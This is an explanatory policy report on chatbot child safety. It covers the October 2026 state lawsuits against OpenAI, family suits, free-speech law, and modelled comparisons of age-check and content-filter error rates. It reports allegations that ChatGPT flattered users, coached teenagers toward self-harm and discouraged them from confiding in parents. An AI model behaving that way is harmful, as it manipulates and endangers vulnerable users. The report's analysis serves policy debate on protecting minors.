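On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. *'OpenAI is hurting kids'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the states' allegations that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust by being agreeable and imitating compassion, and that ChatGPT then gave dangerous medical advice and coached some users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents, and Arkansas and Montana accuse OpenAI of unlawfully collecting children's data. The states want penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works.

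OpenAI replied that ChatGPT has protections for teenagers that many other AI products lack. It told Levy it wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". No court has yet ruled on whether the allegations are true. Other states had already sued chatbot companies on their own, including Kentucky in January 2026 and Florida in June.

The eight states rely on consumer protection law, so they don't need a chatbot statute. They allege in part that OpenAI misled the public about safety, which they could try to prove without showing that ChatGPT caused any particular death. Companies therefore have a reason to be careful with words such as "safe". A published miss rate of 12% would be embarrassing, but it would be harder to call deceptive than a vague assurance. Similar suits by nearly every state led to Meta's settlement in August, which Levy puts at $18 billion.

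Families have brought the best-known cases. Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in them. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, saying that he was already at risk, that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had broken its terms by using it without a parent's permission and bypassing its safeguards. No check on that permission is described, which weakens this part of the defence. The claims were still unproven when New York's legislature passed its bill in 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* described them as the family's allegation.

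In an earlier case, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. The companies argued that the Constitution protected the chatbot's words as free speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the output as speech. Character.AI and Google settled several cases involving minors in early 2026, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*. No jury decided whether the chatbots in those cases had caused the harm.

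### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment limits what US states can demand of chatbot companies. Critics object that age checks make adults prove their age before they can read or write lawful things, and that some adults will stay away to protect their privacy. NetChoice argues that New York's age checks create a privacy risk for every user. Critics also object to rules on what a chatbot may say, such as New York's bans on flattery and personal opinions. If a chatbot's answers count as speech, these rules restrict speech because of its content.

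In June 2025, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* to uphold a Texas law that requires age verification on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. Courts usually apply *strict scrutiny* to laws that restrict speech because of its content, which means the state must have a compelling reason and use the least restrictive means. The majority chose a milder test, *intermediate scrutiny*, which requires a law to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. It reasoned that a state may demand proof of age because minors have no right to such material, and that the burden on adults is only incidental. In dissent, Justice Elena Kagan argued that the law directly burdened speech that adults have a right to see and should have faced strict scrutiny.

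This ruling would probably help a state defend a law requiring an age check before a chatbot writes erotica. Adults would have to prove their age only for erotica, so the burden might be lighter than in Texas. The Texas law would be unlikely to apply to ChatGPT, even with an adult mode, because sexual material would presumably make up far less than a third of its answers.

The ruling offers much less support for a law that requires proof of age to use a chatbot at all, because most of what ChatGPT writes is lawful for minors to read. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and refused to create a new category of speech that states could keep from children. A rule that stops chatbots from expressing opinions to a 16-year-old seems closer to the video game ban than to limits on pornography.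 California and New York avoid the most obvious conflict by restricting features instead of excluding minors, but a company could still challenge individual restrictions.

States can reply that they are regulating a product's design rather than speech. Nobody at OpenAI writes or approves each answer, and a rule that turns off notifications or limits memory applies regardless of what the chatbot says. That argument is stronger for time limits than for a ban on chatbots expressing opinions. Even if a chatbot has no right to speak, its users may have a right to receive information from it. The Supreme Court has not decided how these principles apply to chatbots.

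The error rates of age checks could become important evidence in such cases. A court applying intermediate scrutiny asks how heavily a law burdens adults, which depends partly on how many adults the checks wrongly reject.

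## What standards have been proposed for developers, and how do their results compare?

Apart from New York's limits on age-check errors, laws rarely state how often a safeguard may fail. Companies, child-safety groups, civil-liberties groups and professional bodies have therefore proposed their own standards. They disagree mainly about whether minors should use general-purpose chatbots at all and how much adults should give up to keep minors safe.

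### Should minors have access?

OpenAI wants to let teenagers use a restricted version of its chatbot. When it began predicting users' ages, it summarized the idea behind its policy framework, the Teen Safety Blueprint, by saying that young people deserve technology that "both expands opportunity and protects their well-being". Its best argument is that teenagers need to learn to use AI before they are adults. OpenAI compares keeping them away from AI with asking an earlier generation to avoid the internet until they turned 18. The comparison supports access to AI for learning, but it doesn't show that teenagers need a chatbot that converses about everything, because they could also learn to use AI with a product that only teaches.

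Common Sense Media agrees with OpenAI in principle that minors should have separate, age-appropriate versions, which Torney and Radesky called "the right direction" on the day ChatGPT for Teens launched. After its tests, however, the organisation's Youth AI Safety Institute called on OpenAI to turn off teenagers' access until independent testing shows that the announced protections work.

The best argument for that demand is that a faulty safeguard can be worse than none. Fowler warns that OpenAI's marketing may give parents "false confidence". A mother who expects an alert if her daughter is in danger may ask fewer questions. But nobody has measured how often this happens. Turning off access would also take away the homework help that most teenagers use ChatGPT for. The institute's recommendations don't set a maximum miss rate for age prediction, so it is unclear how good OpenAI's system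 would have to be before teenagers could return.

Anthropic bars minors from its own app but lets other organisations use its models to build products for minors. Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* cites tutoring and test preparation as uses that could greatly benefit young people. Anthropic's guidelines for these organisations recommend age checks, filtering and monitoring, and require them to tell users that they are talking to AI. Anthropic may also supply a child-safety system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions on how to behave with children.

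Anthropic reasons that these organisations are "best situated" to know how their users will behave. A company that runs a maths tutor can block everything except maths, which a general-purpose chatbot can't do. But the safeguards depend on organisations that may have little experience of child safety. Anthropic says it audits them periodically and may ask those with many violations to add the safeguards they lack, but some children may already have been harmed by then.

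A product built for education can still be unsafe. 5Rights Foundation's *Growing up in the Online World* (2026) describes an audit of MagicSchool AI, a platform for teachers. When a child in the UK expressed suicidal thoughts, the platform at first gave only American emergency contacts, and British ones only after several more prompts.

The 5Rights Foundation, an international children's-rights organisation, argues that children have rights to information, expression and participation, but no right to any particular product. It compares chatbots with toys and medicines, which must meet safety standards before children can have them. It would bar under-13s from chatbots and other personalised services. An independent body would have to certify a chatbot before 13- to 18-year-olds could use it, and until then the government could use "circuit breaker" measures to pause it. Taken literally,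 this would close ChatGPT to British teenagers for now. Common Sense Media wants much the same result, although the foundation starts from children's right to participate.

UNICEF puts more weight on how AI is designed than on restricting children's access. Its *Child Centric AI* says filters, age checks and parental controls are necessary, but that on their own they "treat children as an afterthought". Its *When AI becomes a friend* (2026) calls for regulators to prevent harm instead of reacting to it. A United Nations brief summarised in CADE's *UN calls for stronger safeguards for children* also warns that age restrictions and verification alone are unlikely to protect children adequately, and could limit their access. The best argument for this position is that children will use chatbots anyway, so developers should design for them from the beginning. The position gives developers a goal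 but doesn't specify how many failures are acceptable.

The American Psychological Association (APA) has chosen to work with OpenAI. *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes plans for resources to help parents and clinicians recognise when a teenager relies too much on AI. Arthur Evans, the APA's chief executive, says the aim is to get knowledge about young people's development to "the people building these systems". Developers seem to need that knowledge, since the Youth AI Safety Institute could detect no meaningful difference in language or content between ChatGPT's responses to accounts registered to 13-year-olds and to 17-year-olds. Working with OpenAI gives psychologists some influence over how ChatGPT treats teenagers, but it may also make the APA seem less independent when it judges the results.

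### Should adults have to prove their age?

In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI's chief executive wants adults to have as much freedom as possible (Altman, 2025). For example, he thinks ChatGPT should flirt with adults who ask it to. For teenagers, he puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom. OpenAI may ask for identity documents in some cases or countries, which he concedes is a "privacy compromise for adults" but calls a "worthy tradeoff".

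The digital rights group EFF objects to age checks. To exclude minors, a company has to check everyone, and EFF's *Age Verification Harms Users of All Ages* (2026) argues that users can never be sure a company has deleted their documents. EFF also argues that checks can shut people out of ordinary services. It feared that the original version of the GUARD Act, the federal bill on age checks for chatbots, could block a high school student from getting help with algebra, because a homework tool that responds warmly might count as an AI companion. Senators later narrowed the bill, but EFF still expects some adults to give up a chatbot rather than verify their age.

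A cryptographic proof can show a chatbot company that a user is over 18 without revealing anything else, so EFF's claim that age checks harm privacy "without fail" is too strong.

EFF's own proposal is more persuasive. It would give users of every age the same privacy protections, because a law that protects only minors forces companies to find out who is a minor. This works well for a rule against training models on private chats, which adults would also welcome. It works less well for erotica, because a company that treats everyone the same must either write it for 13-year-olds or refuse to write it for anyone. A company that refuses everyone doesn't need to check ages for that purpose.

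### Four policies on explicit content

The comparison below uses the earlier assumptions. Each week, 100 million minors use the chatbot, and 5% of them, or 5 million, ask for explicit content. Age prediction misses 12% of minors. The filter fails for 1% of the minors it should protect. An age check, such as a selfie, wrongly passes 5% of the minors who try it.

- *Open to predicted adults*: As calculated earlier, the total is 644,000. This includes 600,000 whom the model takes for adults and 44,000 for whom the filter fails.
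- *Open to anyone who passes an age check*: If all 5 million try, 250,000 pass. The filter fails for 1% of the other 4.75 million, or 47,500. The total is about 298,000.
- *Open only to those who pass both*: Of the 600,000 whom the model takes for adults, 5% also pass the check, or 30,000. The filter fails for 1% of the other 4.97 million, or 49,700. The total is about 80,000.
- *Barred for everyone*: The filter fails for 1% of the 5 million. The total is 50,000.

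Two of the assumptions are especially uncertain. The age check might let 20% of minors through if it has no challenge age or allows unlimited attempts, and the filter might fail 10% of the time against teenagers who share tricks. The table shows the effect of changing each assumption separately.

| Policy | Minors exposed in a week | If the check passes 20% | If the filter fails 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
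| Open to predicted adults | 644,000 | 644,000 | 1.04 million |
| Open to anyone who passes a check | 298,000 | 1.04 million | 725,000 |
| Open only to those who pass both | 80,000 | 169,000 | 527,000 |
| Barred for everyone | 50,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 |

An age check protects more minors than age prediction only if it wrongly passes less than the 12% of minors that prediction misses. A weak selfie check could therefore be worse than none, even though it looks stricter. If the content filter is poor, requiring both an age check and age prediction is almost as safe as banning explicit content, because most of the exposed minors would get explicit content under either policy. In that case, the developer should improve the filter first.

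The estimate for requiring both assumes that the two methods make independent errors, but a 17-year-old who writes like an adult may also look like one. If 15% of the missed minors passed the check instead of 5%, the total would be about 139,000, still less than half of what the check alone would allow. However, many minors who ask for a sex scene on impulse wouldn't bother to take a selfie for it, which would lower the estimates for both policies that use a check.

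The estimate for predicted adults also does not account for appeals, which ChatGPT users can make with a selfie. If all 4.4 million recognised minors who ask for explicit content appealed, 220,000 would pass, and the total would rise from 644,000 to about 862,000.

### What each policy costs adults

To compare the drawbacks, suppose the chatbot has 800 million adult users, and 10% of them, or 80 million, want explicit content in a given week. Suppose also that age prediction misclassifies 5% of adults as minors, and that 60% of adults asked to take an age check complete it. The 800 million figure is based on press reports, and the rest are assumptions.

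| Policy | Adults asked to take a check | Adults who want explicit content but don't get it |
|---|---|---|
| Open to predicted adults, without appeals | None | 4 million |
| Open to anyone who passes a check | 80 million | 32 million |
| Open only to those who pass both | 76 million | 34.4 million |
| Barred for everyone | None | 80 million |

If a company already requires an age check, it gains a lot by using age prediction too. Adding prediction spares about 218,000 more minors a week, but 2.4 million more adults go without, or 11 for each additional minor. OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once they have passed a check, so it would have to change that practice. It would also need another way for adults to appeal, such as an identity document.

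A complete ban on erotica protects only about 30,000 more minors than using both checks, while 45.6 million more adults go without, or about 1,500 adults for each minor. That ratio makes the ban look excessive, although adults can easily find erotica elsewhere. The ban is also the only one of the four policies that restricts minors' access without having to identify them, and it means 76 million adults don't have to send a selfie or document. A company that expects little profit from erotica has good reason to prefer it.

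### Does an adults-only rule protect minors?

An adults-only rule protects the minors it keeps out, but it also gives the others a reason to hide their age. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that 100 minors want to use a chatbot, 30 of them claim to be adults, and age prediction identifies 18 of those 30 as minors. If the chatbot has a teen mode, 88 of the minors get it and the other 12 get adult settings.

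Now suppose the company bars minors. The 70 who would have given their real age must either leave or lie. If half of them lie, 65 minors claim to be adults. If the company's software recognises the same share as before, it removes 39 of them, and 26 remain in the adult product. The rule cuts the number of minors on the service from 100 to 26 but more than doubles the number with adult settings.

The risk to those 26 depends on what the adult product allows. If it bars explicit content for everyone, they are hardly more likely to see any than in teen mode. But they still have no linked parent to alert and no teen limits on role-play or dieting advice. The 74 who are kept out are safe from this chatbot, but some will switch to one with weaker protections.

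The 5Rights Foundation makes a similar objection to age limits in general. It argues that such limits are "imperfectly implementable", so children still get in, but without the protections they should have. A company also has less reason to develop those protections if it can say that it has no young users.

Anthropic uses age information from app stores in addition to what users claim. Some US states require app stores to verify users' ages and pass the results to developers, and Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* explains that the Claude mobile app blocks anyone the store identifies as under 18. A child may avoid this check by using a browser. If such signals caught half of the 26 minors in the example, 13 would remain on the service, about the same number as would get adult settings on a service with a teen mode.

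The Youth AI Safety Institute recommends a much stricter version, in which OpenAI would treat everyone as underage unless verified as an adult. If an age check wrongly passes 5% of minors as adults, only five of 100 minors would get in, even if all of them tried. However, if 60% of 800 million adults completed the check, the other 320 million would lose all access to ChatGPT until they did.

A safe default, which gives unverified users teen mode, would keep as many minors away from adult settings as shutting unverified users out, and it would burden those 320 million adults much less. Whether this is good enough depends on how well teen mode works. If it handles a crisis so badly that a teenager would be better off without ChatGPT, Common Sense Media is right to want minors out for now. Common Sense Media's tests found serious failures, but they didn't compare teenagers who use ChatGPT with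 teenagers who don't.

### What the technical standards cover

The IEEE, an engineers' association, published an international standard for age assurance, IEEE 2089.1, in 2024. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its sister body for electrical technology, the IEC, followed with ISO/IEC 27566-1 in 2025.

| | ISO/IEC 27566-1 | IEEE 2089.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Age assurance systems in general, including estimation and inference from behaviour | Online age verification |
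| Main content | A common framework for describing how a system works and performs, and how it protects privacy and security | How to specify, evaluate and deploy a system, and how confident a service can be in its results |
| Decides how accurate a chatbot's age check must be? | No | No |

Standards like these make companies' claims comparable by giving them a shared vocabulary. Without one, two vendors could both report "95% accuracy" when one means that it catches 95% of minors and the other that it classifies 95% of all users correctly. But a developer could follow a standard carefully and still miss 12% of minors, so a lawmaker, regulator or company still has to decide which level of accuracy a particular use requires.

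Age prediction is also harder to certify than a face scan. A laboratory can test a vendor's face-scan software on photographs of people whose ages are known and apply the result, with some caution, to many services. The accuracy of age prediction depends on each account's history and on data that only the chatbot company holds, so an auditor would need access to the company's systems.

Neither standard covers what happens after the age check, such as filtering answers or alerting parents. IEEE 2089, a broader standard on designing age-appropriate digital services, draws on the 5Rights Foundation's principles, but it dates from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In August 2026 the British standards body BSI (2026) listed frameworks for chatbot safety and certification programmes for child safety among the areas that need action.

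Participants at a BSI roundtable suggested a certification or trust mark modelled on ISO/IEC 27001, a widely used cybersecurity standard. Certification under that standard shows that an organisation manages its security risks systematically, but doesn't guarantee that nobody will break in. Parents could learn from a similar child-safety mark that a developer tests its filters and corrects faults, but not how many explicit answers get through. They would learn more if the certificate also included error rates. The 5Rights Foundation's proposal is stronger in that a developer without a certificate couldn't offer its chatbot to minors.

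### What error rate would be reasonable?

The simplest standard is a fixed maximum error rate. New York sets one for age checks, and the Youth AI Safety Institute's 95% threshold for crisis responses works similarly. A fixed rate is easy to audit and gives every child the same protection, whichever chatbot they use. But it doesn't account for how many minors use a chatbot. If 100 million do and 1 in 1,000 of them is in crisis in a given week, a chatbot that responds properly 95% of the time meets the threshold but fails 5,000 minors in crisis that week.

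A developer can lower its miss rate by putting more adults in teen mode, so a useful standard must also limit the share of adults the system mistakes for minors.

A standard can also scale with the severity of the harm and the number of users. The 5Rights Foundation wants developers' duties to depend on risk, and the Youth AI Safety Institute rates each harm by its severity and likelihood. Suppose a regulator allowed each chatbot to expose at most 100,000 minors a week to explicit content. Under the assumptions above, a chatbot with 100 million young users that wrote erotica for users it predicted to be adults could misclassify only about 1% of minors as adults.

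On its own, however, this limit would be far too lenient for small companies. If a chatbot had 1 million young users and 5% of them asked for explicit content, the chatbot could provide it to all 50,000 and stay well within the limit. Each of those children would be much less safe than a child on the larger service. A regulator could avoid this by setting a maximum rate for all services and a stricter one for the largest services and the most serious harms.

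A standard could instead require developers to use the best method available. It would become stricter as technology improves, without anyone having to update a numerical limit. On parental alerts, for example, OpenAI's head of youth and families told Engadget for *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* that the company aims to notify parents within an hour. Some mental health apps for teenagers phone a parent within 15 minutes, so an hour is slower than the best available. The institute accepts that some difference is reasonable for a product as large as ChatGPT.

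Deciding what "best" means is difficult. Checking passports would probably identify the most minors, but it would exclude adults without documents and intrude on everyone else's privacy. The standard also requires little of developers if every available method is poor.

A combination seems most sensible. The regulator would set maximum error rates for both minors and adults, with stricter limits for younger children and more serious harms, and would lower the limits when a better method is shown to work. The limits should apply to real users as well as laboratory tests.

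### "Industry standards" and "never foolproof"

OpenAI defended its reported 12% miss rate by saying that the system met industry standards and that no system could be completely foolproof. Outsiders can't check the claim about industry standards without comparable figures from other chatbot companies. Josh Golin, who heads the child-advocacy group Fairplay, told Engadget that ChatGPT for Teens came with "no accountability mechanism".

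Even where figures exist, they vary too much to define an industry norm. At the same challenge age, the best face scan in US government tests passed about 2% of 17-year-olds as adults, and the worst passed about half. OpenAI could also fairly object to a direct comparison between face scans and age prediction, because age prediction has to work without asking the user for anything.

A shared norm can also be too low. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather warnings. Most other tugs lacked them too, but the court reasoned that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a useful device. Chatbot companies could similarly all neglect an affordable safeguard.

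The second part of OpenAI's defence is true, but it would be equally true at a miss rate of 1%, 12% or 50%. The defence would be stronger if OpenAI published its error rates and showed why it couldn't reasonably lower them. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights wants companies to be required to show that they err on the side of caution with minors, and wants outside auditors to test OpenAI's age prediction.

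A developer also chooses what depends on its age check. A miss rate of 12% does little damage if age prediction only decides who sees break reminders. Under the assumptions above, the same rate exposes hundreds of thousands of minors a week if age prediction controls access to erotica. Because no age check is perfect, developers have reason to rely on it less when the possible harm is greater.
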